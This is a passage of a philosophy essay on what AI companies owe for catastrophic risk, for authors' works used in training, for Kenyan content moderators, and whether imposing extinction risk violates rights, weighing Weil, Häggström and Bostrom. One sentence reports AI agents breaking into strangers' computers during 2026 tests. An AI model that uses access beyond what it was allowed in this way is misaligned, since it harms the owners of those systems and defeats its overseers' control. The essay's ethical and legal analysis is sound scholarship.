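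Deaths are more difficult because nobody can compensate the dead. Endörfer accepts that a practice almost certain to kill someone is wrong unless banning it would cause people a comparable loss. Ambulances, for example, may speed because speeding saves more lives than it takes. By this standard, convenience for the rest of its million users would not justify keeping the chatbot that will foreseeably drive ten of them to suicide. The chatbot would also have to prevent deaths, perhaps by talking other users out of killing themselves.

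That result is very demanding, and it may be too strict for users who benefit from the product themselves. Endörfer deliberately chose a case in which the people at risk gain nothing, so Jeb is more like a student shot by a stranger who used ChatGPT than like someone who uses it every day.

### When nobody is left to pay

Corrective justice cannot address extinction, because no one would be left to pay or receive compensation. Even a much smaller disaster could cause more harm than any company could repair. At $10 million per life, a million deaths would require $10 trillion in compensation, and a company worth $500 billion could pay only a twentieth of that. Liability therefore gives the company no more reason to prevent such a disaster than to prevent one that causes $500 billion in harm, and it gives the company no reason to prevent extinction.

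In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for uninsurable risks, meaning those where the damage would be too great for a developer or its insurer to cover. Since courts can't collect after such a disaster, he wants them to charge for the risk beforehand, in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse. The developer would compensate the victim and also pay punitive damages that reflect the larger danger, even if it had not acted maliciously or recklessly. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check how safe the developers' systems are.

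For example, suppose that an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected loss is

8 billion × $10 million × 0.000001 = $80 billion

If the system is expected to cause 20 smaller accidents of a related kind, punitive damages of $4 billion in each would make the developer bear the whole expected cost. The method works badly when few smaller accidents are expected. If the chance of a single smaller accident were only 1 percent, the damages would have to be $8 trillion, which no developer could pay. If a system caused no accidents before a catastrophe, its developer would never pay anything under this method.

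Weil wants the added charge to vary between lawsuits and to be largest where the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the large risk. An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computers, as several did during tests in 2026, is a better candidate for a large charge than a chatbot that gives bad tax advice. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa's suit against OpenAI already includes a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents.

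American courts would probably resist the proposal. They usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. A $4 billion charge would be 400 times a victim's compensation of $10 million.

Someone who agrees with Weinrib has a deeper objection. The compensation repairs a wrong between the developer and the victim, but the extra $4 billion is meant to deter, and deterrence gives no reason to pay it to this victim rather than to anyone else. She would receive all of it, though eight billion people shared the danger. Some American states already take part of any punitive damages for public funds. A legislature could do the same with Weil's charge, so that the victim received compensation for her own loss and the rest funded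 work on the larger risk.

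## What firms owe for benefiting from others' data and labor

Someone who injures another person owes repair because of what she did. Some philosophers think people can also owe something because of what they received, even if they did nothing wrong. Suppose a farmer spitefully diverts a stream away from Ana's land, and the water happens to reach Ben's fields, which yield a record crop. The farmer then dies penniless. Ben didn't ask for any of this, but it seems wrong for him to keep the whole surplus while Ana goes without.

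Daniel Butt, the best-known defender of the beneficiary-pays principle, holds in *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable* that people can acquire duties of corrective justice by involuntarily receiving benefits that stem from injustice. In the more exact version in Bazargan-Forward (2020), *What do the Innocent Beneficiaries of Wrongdoing Owe?*, the beneficiary has an enforceable duty to hand over benefits to the victim because she gained from the wrong, whether or not she caused it or wanted the gain. She owes no more than she gained. If Ana lost $10,000 and Ben gained $4,000, Ben owes at most $4,000.

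Butt accepts that defenders of the principle must both persuade skeptics and explain its limits. The second task looks harder, because so much wealth comes from past injustice. If burglars force a bookshop to close for a week, its rival will sell more books, but few people think the rival must hand over the extra profit. Barry and Wiens (2014) propose that innocent beneficiaries have special duties only if they sustain a wrongful harm by receiving and keeping the benefit. Ben sustains such a harm as long as he keeps Ana's water. The rival bookseller doesn't, because her extra profit never belonged to the other shop.

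### What each argument has to prove

A firm that profits from other people's data or labor may face any of four arguments for payment.

| Argument | What the claimant must show | What she can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-based repair | The firm wronged her and caused her loss | Her loss |
| Beneficiary pays | Someone wronged her and the firm gained from it | The firm's gain, up to her loss |
| Unjust enrichment | The firm gained at her expense without a valid basis, such as a gift or contract | The firm's gain |
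| Exploitation | The firm took advantage of her weak position to get unfair terms | The difference between those terms and fair ones |

*The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* notes that the beneficiary-pays principle has parallels in the law of unjust enrichment. But unjust enrichment does not require an injustice. If a bank mistakenly pays $1,000 into the wrong account, the account holder has to return it even though nobody did anything wrong. If she spent the money in good faith on something she would not otherwise have bought, courts may reduce what she owes.

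Exploitation differs from the other three because the victim can agree to the deal and gain from it. A tow-truck driver who charges a stranded motorist $5,000 for a $200 tow leaves him better off than if she had driven past. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer thought such a deal could still be wrong, but he was puzzled by how helping on harsh terms could be worse than driving past, if she was free to do that. One answer is that people can take on duties by choosing to deal with someone. For example, an employer has to keep the workplace safe, even though nobody has to become an employer.

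### Books, art and web text

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for using pirated copies of their books to train its chatbot Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, the exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. But he found that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a central library. The parties then agreed to settle the case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026.

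Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports a payment of about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Authors or publishers have claimed about 91 percent of them. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), the judge rejected objections that the sum was too small and that the deal wrongly excluded some copyright owners. She awarded the authors' lawyers just over $101 million of the $187.5 million they requested. Some authors and publishers opted out and are suing separately.

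The settlement covers only books with a standard book number whose copyright owners had registered them promptly with the US Copyright Office. It leaves out many foreign and self-published writers, whose books Anthropic may have pirated in the same way. The 482,000 covered books are about 7 percent of the 7 million copies, although many of those copies were duplicates. Painters, photographers and people who write on the web get nothing from the settlement.

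In the table's terms, the settlement is fault-based repair for piracy. Anthropic also bought printed books, scanned them and trained on the scans. Alsup held that this was lawful, and the settlement pays nothing for it. If training on a book without permission is itself a wrong, the settlement does not compensate for that wrong.

Judges disagree about whether training AI on copyrighted work is lawful. Alsup compared authors' complaint that Claude will produce competing books to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but only because the authors had argued it badly. He thought training would often be unlawful because a model, unlike a schoolchild, can flood the market with works that compete with the originals. In an earlier case, a Delaware court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used a rival's summaries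 of court decisions to build a competing legal search tool, but the judge let Ross appeal before trial. An Anthropic lawyer said in a statement quoted by Claims Journal that Alsup's ruling on fair use "remains the law today", but other courts don't have to follow it.

The moral argument depends on a similar point. The beneficiary-pays principle requires an injustice, so if training on a published book wrongs nobody, the principle doesn't apply, however much the company earns. An author claiming unjust enrichment would still have to show that the company gained at her expense, which would be hard for a novelist whose sales hold up. An illustrator whose clients now use a model trained on her pictures has a better case, though a human rival who had studied the same pictures would owe her nothing. The difference between the model and the rival must lie in the scale of the copying and the speed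 at which a model competes, which is roughly Chhabria's point.

### What one text adds to a model

Even if authors have a claim, it is hard to say how large it is. A model could not exist without texts to train on, but leaving out any single book would make almost no difference, so each text's contribution is close to nothing if it is measured by the effect of removing that text.

Suppose a model is worth $300 and works only if it is trained on at least two of three texts. Removing any one text doesn't lower the model's value, so if credit depends on the value lost by removing a text, each text gets $0 and none of the $300 is assigned. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed adding the contributors in every possible order and averaging the value each one adds. The model starts working when the second text is added, and each text is second in a third of the orders, so each gets $100. The calculation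 should also include engineers and chip makers, who would get most of the credit.

For real models, the shares would be tiny. If $10 billion of a company's gain came from 10 trillion words of text, and each word counted equally, the share for a 100,000-word novel would be $100 and the share for a 500-word blog post would be 50 cents. Partial aggregationists would say that no number of 50-cent losses outweighs a death. But the small size of each loss does not make the company the owner of the money. A bank clerk who skims a cent from each of 100 million accounts must return a million dollars, even though no customer would notice the loss.

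### Data workers in Kenya

The Kenyan workers who label data and moderate content agreed to do the work, and the companies that use it often hire them through contractors. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that OpenAI hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to label violent and sexual text for training a filter to detect it. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023), the labelers earned $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour.

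The gap alone does not prove exploitation. Sama answered that the $12.50 also covered its overheads, benefits and supervisors. It has also said that it offered the moderators it hired for Meta four times the local minimum wage and unlimited mental health support (Associated Press, 2026). Meta says its contractors must pay above the local industry standard and provide on-site support from trained practitioners. But the minimum wage is a poor guide to a fair price for work that may traumatize people. A better test is what pay the workers would have accepted if they had known what they would see and had another decent job available.

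The moderators describe watching videos of children being molested and women being killed, for hours on end and with too little access to counselors. For their lawsuit, Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed 144 of them. He diagnosed all of them with post-traumatic stress disorder and rated the symptoms severe or extremely severe in about four-fifths. These figures are strong evidence that many of those suing are badly hurt, but they cannot show how common such injuries are among moderators in general, because people who sue are more likely than their colleagues to be ill.

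Nothias (2026) recounts the litigation in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay and union busting. In March 2023, after Meta decided to close the Nairobi moderation hub, 183 moderators sued over their dismissal. They also alleged that Meta had told its next contractor not to hire them. Meta replied that it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. A judge held that Meta was their "true employer", partly because they used Facebook's software to review content. Mediation failed in 2023.

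In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal let both cases go ahead. It also set aside a lower court's orders on the moderators' working conditions, because the judge had made final orders at a preliminary stage (*Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*, The Citizen). The labor court postponed a ruling in the moderators' case again in February 2026, according to Tech-ish. Thirty former moderators have since sued for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). Facebook's American moderators waited less time. In 2020 the company agreed to pay $52 million to more than 10,000 of them, with at least $1,000 each, without admitting wrongdoing.

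### When the contractor disappears

In November 2026 Sama told its creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets, and it blamed lawsuits (Perrigo 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). A moderator who wins a judgment against Sama may therefore collect little. The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, is calling for compensation and objects that workers have to pursue a contractor while the company that benefits stays uninvolved (Ngugi 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

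The beneficiary-pays principle suits this complaint well. If Sama wronged its moderators, Meta may owe them something even if it never employed them and knew nothing of their conditions. But the amount could be small. If proper counseling and breaks would have cost $3,000 per moderator and one moderator's illness cost her $40,000, Meta would owe her under this principle only the part of the $3,000 that it saved through a cheaper contract. If the courts confirm that Meta employed her, as her lawyers have argued for years, and find that it neglected her safety, it would owe her the full $40,000.

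Pressure on companies can also cost workers their jobs. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 layoffs after Meta ended a major contract for data labeling. About two months earlier, Sama workers had told journalists that they were seeing private footage from Meta's smart glasses, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). The timing does not prove that Meta retaliated. Some of those workers may well have preferred poor terms to no job. This gives campaigners a reason to demand better pay and counseling instead of canceled contracts, but it doesn't make the old terms fair.

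### Users and other innocent beneficiaries

If gaining from a wrong is enough to create a duty, users have one too. Facebook's users have seen fewer videos of murders because moderators in Nairobi watched and removed them, and a subscriber who pays $20 for chatbot help worth $50 to her gains $30. Many authors also use chatbots, so they would owe this duty as users and be owed it as writers whose work was used in training.

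Most users probably owe very little. They did not choose the training data or the contractor, and they could not return their share of the benefit to anyone in particular. On Barry and Wiens's test, a subscriber might help sustain the harm by rewarding a company that underpays its workers, but her subscription makes hardly any difference. The simplest way to collect what she owes is to make the company pay and let it raise its prices.

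A start-up is in a position like Ben's if it built a product on someone else's model without knowing that the model's makers had used pirated books. It should perhaps give up some of what it still has, but not money it has already paid out in wages. *The Beneficiary Pays Principle and Strict Liability* (Couto 2017) compares duties like this with those of people who cause harm without fault. Anthropic could not claim to have benefited innocently from pirated books, since it downloaded them itself.

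### Payments, funds and levies

Paying each person separately works when there is a list of claimants and each payment is large enough to be worth sending. *Bartz* met both conditions, with lawyers' fees of about $210 a book. Payments to underpaid data workers could meet them too, since payroll records show who worked and for how long. If each blog post earned its writer only 50 cents, the cost of finding the writers would use up the money.

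Goodin and Barry (2014), in *Benefiting from the Wrongdoing of Others*, point out that matters are simpler when a beneficiary can return what she received to its rightful owner, but that in real cases this is often impossible. A collective fund is a reasonable substitute. Writers' and artists' societies could run it and use the money for grants, pensions or legal costs. The fund would miss some people whose work the company used and reward others whose work it did not use, but the money would at least reach the right professions.

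A levy would need even less proof. Germany already charges makers of copiers and other devices a fee, which collecting societies pass on to authors. A 1 percent levy on an AI company with $20 billion in revenue would raise $200 million, or $20 each for 10 million writers and artists. But unless the law gave a discount for licenses, a company that licensed all its data would pay the same as one that pirated it, which would make the levy closer to a tax than to repair.

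*Algorithmic Reparation*, a 2021 article by Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang, argues that the usual mathematical tests of fairness treat people alike even though society has not, so systems that pass can still reproduce old inequalities. It calls on developers to build systems that actively undo disadvantage and to scrap those that can't. A hiring program might, for example, give extra weight to applicants from groups that employers have long excluded. This could help many people who will never benefit from a lawsuit. But it would not pay a novelist for her book or a moderator for her treatment, and it would often help people other than those the company had wronged. Hopkins and colleagues use "reparation" more narrowly, to mean compensation after a harm, as distinct from stopping, correcting or preventing the harm.

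### Spending the money on safety instead

If a company owes money as repair or as unjust enrichment, it may not keep that money and spend it on preventing a catastrophe, even though doing so would benefit authors and moderators along with everybody else. Dana could not settle her debt to her neighbor by giving to a malaria charity for the same reason. The same holds for an exploited worker's missing wages. The company can ask the people it owes to donate their shares, and some might agree.

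The answer is less obvious for innocent beneficiaries. They owe the victim in particular, on Bazargan-Forward's formulation. But someone could hold that the gains are tainted and that beneficiaries need only give them up for some good purpose. Funding AI safety research would then do as well as compensating the victims. This view is hard to accept while the victims are alive and need the money. For example, Ben would not satisfy Ana's claim by donating the profit from her water to flood defenses.

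The case for funding safety research instead of compensating victims is more plausible when nobody can find the victims or when each would get a few cents. Even then, the company should not choose the purpose, because it would naturally prefer research its own staff could do. In *Bartz*, Anthropic does not get back unclaimed money. At $3,000 per book, the unclaimed 9 percent of the books comes to about $130 million. Authors would have less reason to complain if a court or a writers' fund gave such a sum to independent safety research than if Anthropic made the same grant.

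None of this limits what a company does with the rest of its money. In the case of the Kenyan labelers, spending on safety and spending on repair also partly overlap, because the labelers were doing safety work. OpenAI used their labels to train its filter to recognize what to block. Decent pay and counseling for the labelers were part of the cost of making ChatGPT safer, and a company that left these out of its safety budget passed that cost on to people earning less than $2 an hour.

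## Whether these views also condemn imposing a risk of extinction

If Arthur treats his ten patients instead of funding AI security research, he fails to reduce a risk that somebody else created. A company that builds an AI system capable of killing everyone creates the risk itself. Defenders of rights treat the two very differently. A critic of expected value can therefore hold that donors may put present victims first and still condemn the company. Her argument would run as follows:

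1. People have a right that others not expose them to a serious risk of death without their consent or an adequate justification.
2. Companies that develop the most advanced AI expose everyone alive to such a risk.
3. They have neither people's consent nor an adequate justification.

If all three premises are true, these companies wrong everyone now, even if no catastrophe ever happens.

### The right not to be put at risk

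Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, imagines someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man. The gun does not go off and the man never finds out, but the player has still violated his rights. No amount of fun could justify the game, bystanders could use force to stop it, and the state could punish the player.

The simplest explanation is that everyone has a right that others not put them at risk of harm. McCarthy (1997) calls this the Risk Thesis and defends it in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*. But if the right were absolute, even making toast would be wrong, because it has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbor. Holm calls this the "Paralysis Problem" in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*.

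McCarthy avoids paralysis by allowing people to infringe the right when they have a good enough reason. He builds on an argument by the philosopher Judith Thomson, though she rejected the Risk Thesis. If people who take what they need to survive, like Feinberg's hiker in the cabin, owe compensation afterward, they seem to have infringed the owner's right, but permissibly. The more an infringement burdens the right-holder, the more good it has to do. McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. The risk from a neighbor making toast is so slight a burden that a pleasant breakfast outweighs it.

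Smith objects that a right is worth little if a desire for toast can outweigh it. One alternative limits the right to risks above a threshold, but this has odd results too. With a threshold of 1 in 500,000, someone could play Russian roulette on a sleeping man without violating his right, if the revolver was picked at random from 100,000 and only one of them held a bullet. Or suppose that dumping a poison in a river would expose a million people to a one-in-a-million risk each, while dumping it in a pond would expose one neighbor to a 1-in-1,000 risk. A threshold can make the river look like the better choice, even though it carries a 63 percent chance of harming somebody.

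McCarthy thinks playing Russian roulette on someone is worse than taking an equally risky Sunday drive because the player intends to put his victim at risk. Smith replies with the example of a man whose toaster is broken and who plays roulette on a neighbor because a third party offers him toast for doing it. This man wants only the toast and doesn't intend to put his neighbor at risk, but he behaves hardly any better than someone who plays for the thrill. AI developers don't intend to endanger anyone either, but by Smith's reasoning that excuses them only if their work offers benefits much more important than toast.

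Smith's own solution is to separate how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. If making toast caused a fatal fire, some unusual fault would have to explain it, while a bullet in the firing chamber would need no special explanation. An AI catastrophe seems more like the bullet case if nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably do what people want.

Driving is also easier to justify because most people drive or benefit from others' driving, and because drivers follow rules and carry insurance. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, adds that an account of acceptable risk must respect the rights of people who impose risks as well as those who bear them. A ban on all driving would wrong drivers, while a ban on building one kind of AI system would restrict people's freedom but stop them from imposing a much larger risk, whose victims insurance could not compensate if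 it led to extinction.

### One percent for each person

Suppose that continuing to develop advanced AI carries a 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected toll is 80 million deaths, but the objection doesn't depend on that figure. Any one person can complain that the developers have exposed her to a 1-in-100 chance of death, and her complaint would be just as strong if she were the only person in danger. McCarthy's Sunday driver imposes a one-in-a-million risk on a man who lives beside the road. The driver would have to pass every week for about 192 years to impose a 1-in-100 risk.

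A critic who refuses to add up claims can therefore still make this objection. A person's claim to a reduction in risk may be weak when the reduction is very small, but here each person bears the full 1 percent risk.

At lower probabilities, the expected death toll can be large even though each person's risk is small. If the chance of extinction were one in a million, the expected toll would still be 8,000, but each person would bear no more risk than from one Sunday drive. A defender of rights could then object only by giving weight to the number of people at risk, as McCarthy does when he treats dumping poison in the river as a million infringements.

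Each company might say that it adds little to the danger because its rivals would carry on without it. Suppose the risk is 10 percent with six companies in the race and 9.9 percent with five. Each company then adds 1 in 1,000 to everyone's risk of death, as much as the poison in the pond adds to one neighbor's risk of harm. If the risk would be the same without one company, that company adds nothing by this measure. But if this excused all six, they would together create a 10 percent risk of extinction without any of them wronging anybody, which is hard to believe.

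People who think warnings of extinction are overblown will reject the second premise. A company whose leaders take the danger seriously is in a poor position to do so. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström 2025) cites a 2023 interview in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25 percent. Häggström also thinks the current risk is in double digits, and argues that developers must show it is small before they release a system.

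The risk might turn out to have been zero. Häggström recalls that physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and judged this very unlikely, but still recommended further work in their report. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people who ordered the test did not know that. If the right against risk covered only dangers that really existed, whatever the evidence, the roulette player could say that his victim was never in danger because the chamber was empty.

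The legal philosopher John Oberdiek also judges risk by the evidence available to a reasonable person. He argues that imposing a risk can harm someone by leaving her fewer safe options, as traps in a field do even if she never steps on one. Rowe argues in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* that risks which depend on evidence in this way do not harm anyone. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, adds that the victim may have as many choices as before, so the lost options are only a metaphor. The reviewer seems right about the sleeping man. Oberdiek's account fits extinction somewhat better, since nobody can move somewhere safer. But the sleeping man's case suggests that people can have a right against risk even if Oberdiek's explanation fails.

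### Asking the passengers

Häggström begins his paper with a taxi passenger travelling with his two closest relatives when a drawbridge starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5. He sees three differences, and thinks all of them call for more restraint from Altman: nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, far more is at stake, and Altman, unlike the driver, does not ask the people he puts at risk.

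OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 without a catastrophe, which is some evidence that the risk was low. But a company that accepts a small risk with every release can create a large total risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2 percent chance of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49 percent.

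Asking everyone for permission is impractical, because if each person had a veto, one refusal could block any project that affects many people. Under majority rule, the minority has not consented. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. An October 2025 public statement organized by the Future of Life Institute similarly called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe.

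A majority vote would not make it permissible to impose a serious risk of death on the minority. But legislatures do permit airports and power stations over some people's objections, and few think this wrongs the objectors as long as each of them bears only a small risk. A vote on superintelligence could at least show that its developers were not deciding for everyone else. It would have to include people far beyond one country, since an American election would leave out about 96 percent of the people at risk. Boarding a plane is not consent to being shot down, and companies likewise cannot treat using a chatbot as consent to extinction.

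Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause extinction. If so, governments may have to act even if voters never ask them to. The argument relies on the precautionary principle, which says that states should not postpone preventive measures against serious and irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. They consider this a general principle of international law and combine it with states' duty to protect life. They note that the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty do not directly address the danger of extinction.

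Druzin and colleagues admit that lawyers disagree about exactly what the precautionary principle requires. The duty they describe would also leave governments some choice, since licensing and inspections might satisfy it without a ban. But the duty would make it harder for a government to defend inaction by saying that experts disagree about the probability.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

The taxi case is easy because five minutes is worth so little. If a passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the bridge, the passengers might well tell the driver to jump. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks this is closer to humanity's position. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might find cures for disease and aging. His argument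 counts only people who are alive now.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, and stays there. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If x is the chance of failure, launching now gives people longer expected lives than never launching as long as

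(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. If success would give people only 60 years, the cutoff falls to 33 percent, or 67 percent if life would also be twice as good.

Developers could also wait while research makes the system safer. In Bostrom's second model, the risk falls by a fixed proportion every year, but 2.5 percent of people die each year in the meantime. His formula for the best launch date implies that developers should launch when the risk has fallen to

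(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (0.0007) and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the answer is about 19 percent, however high the risk was to begin with. At that point, waiting another year would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But it would also cost an extra 2.4 percent of people their lives, and each of them would lose an 81 percent chance of a very long life. The gain and the loss cancel out.

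The assumed risk in the table starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The waiting times come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and they determine the risk at launch. Each row adds an assumption to those in the row above.

| Assumption | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 11.3 years | 15% |
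| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Extra years add less to an already long life | 8.4 years | 21% |

Even in the most cautious row, the accepted risk amounts to 1.2 billion expected deaths. Bostrom's practical advice is to develop the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it fully, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the finished system to study. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as by driving the work underground or leaving it to militaries. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

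The precautionary principle does not refute Bostrom, since deaths that occur while people wait are irreversible too. His assumptions are easier to attack. He leaves aside who will benefit most from superintelligence, but a poor person can't assume she will get the life-extending treatment. If she had only a 1 percent chance of getting it and would otherwise live another 40 years, success would give her 53.6 expected years instead of 1,400, and the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk in the simplest model would fall from 97 to 25 percent.

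Doctors might also learn to slow aging without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that waiting 50 years might make sense if people could foresee the rate of age-related decline falling by 90 percent within five years. He does not estimate how likely such a fall is, although it could change his conclusion more than most of the variables he models.

### Whether a good prospect can replace consent

A surgeon needs the patient's permission even when the operation is clearly the best choice. She may operate without it if he is unconscious and will die before he can answer, but that exception doesn't apply to the public, who can be asked. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes Bostrom's paper for not discussing consent at all. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

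People may also want something other than the longest expected life. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. Häggström suspects that most would refuse even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. If he is right, a developer who went ahead because of Bostrom's calculation would be overriding people's wishes for their own good.

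Claims-based views have more trouble than rights-based views condemning such a gamble. If everyone's prospects improve, nobody has a complaint ex ante, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument against relying on prospects has no force when everyone shares the same fate. A defender of rights can reply that even if a gamble improves someone's prospects, others do not have the authority to accept it for them. For example, a broker who honestly believes a risky fund is a good bet for her client still may not invest his savings in it without asking him. This reply gets weaker as the benefit grows, unless the right is absolute. On McCarthy's view, a large enough good can justify imposing a risk without consent, so he would have to ask whether Bostrom's estimates are reliable and whether there is a safer way to get the same benefit.

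The best launch date also differs between people, depending on how long they have left to live. Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and falls by a tenth each year. By Bostrom's formula, someone with eight years left should want an immediate launch, while a child with 70 years left should want to wait about 14 years, until the risk is 11 percent.

| | Expected years if the launch is now | Expected years if it is in 14 years |
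|---|---|---|
| Person with 8 years left | 700 | about 220 |
| Child with 70 years left | 700 | about 1,030 |

The formula assumes a constant yearly risk of death. Real children seldom die young, so they would have reason to wait even longer. Both people in the table do better with an immediate launch than with none, but the child can fairly say that no launch is the wrong comparison, because she bears an extra 39 percentage points of risk so that older people don't miss the benefits.

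Bostrom says in a footnote that the chance of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. His simplest model would then favor a launch that was certain to kill 96 percent of people, chosen at random, so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept this. Bostrom could reply that killing some people for the sake of others is unfair in a way that a shared gamble is not, because in the gamble nobody gains from anyone else's death. That reply is fair, but it implies that longer expected lives are not enough to justify a launch.

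### Whether priority to the dying favors speed

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off makes the best launch date earlier. People who are sick, old or poor have less to lose if a launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well, and the sick and the old can't wait.

This depends on how lifespan affects who is worse off. The old get priority if people are worse off when they have fewer years left, and the young do if people are worse off when they have lived fewer years so far. Bostrom rejects the second measure with the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a therapy that lets them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it. He finds total lifespan a more plausible measure, which would give the two equal claims.

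Bostrom also considers the view that a life is complete at about age 70. On that view, the old have little to gain and the young could lose most of a normal life, so the best launch date would be much later. He thinks the view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they should get priority over children.

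Bostrom gives extra weight to people who would be badly off without superintelligence. An ex post prioritarian also gives extra weight to people who end up badly off because the launch fails, such as a child who dies at ten. The table shows the highest risk at which launching immediately is better than never launching, if success adds 1,400 years and failure kills immediately.

| | Every year counts equally | Square root of total lifespan | Logarithm of total lifespan |
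|---|---|---|---|
| Child of 10 who would otherwise live to 80 | 95% | 83% | 58% |
| Person of 80 who would otherwise live to 88 | 99% | 99% | 97% |

This kind of priority greatly weakens the child's case for a launch and barely changes the old person's. It therefore favors caution over speed, although a 58 percent cutoff is still very high.

Defenders of rights can add that a dying person's claim to help does not entitle rescuers to put others in serious danger. An ambulance may speed through a city because it exposes each pedestrian to only a tiny risk, but it may not drive along a crowded sidewalk, even if the patient will die otherwise. Someone who wants superintelligence soon might answer that a government that bans it is stopping others from rescuing the sick, not just failing to rescue them itself, like a man who holds back a surgeon at gunpoint. But he may hold her back if her operation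 would release a gas that could kill everyone in the next ward. Whether he should depends on how likely that is and whether she could operate safely later.

### What extinction adds to eight billion deaths

The objection from rights so far treats extinction as a very large number of deaths, but philosophers disagree about whether there is more to it. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of what it does to people as it happens, such as killing them or making them suffer, so if everyone freely decided to have no children, humanity could die out without anything bad happening. On further-loss views, the absence of people afterward is bad too, because of the good lives that nobody will live or the art and science that nobody will continue. Parfit, who held a view of this kind, thought the difference between killing 99 percent of people and killing everyone was much greater than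 the difference between peace and killing 99 percent.

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns uses Scanlon's contractualism to ask who could reasonably reject a principle that permitted extinction. She argues that people who never come to exist cannot, since nobody wrongs them by not creating them. The loss of civilization is not by itself a reason to reject the principle, because contractualists consider only reasons that individual people have. But people alive at the time can object to being killed or hurt, and to the despair of knowing that everything they care about will end with them. On her account, extinction is wrong when people suffer these harms against their will, as they would in an AI catastrophe.

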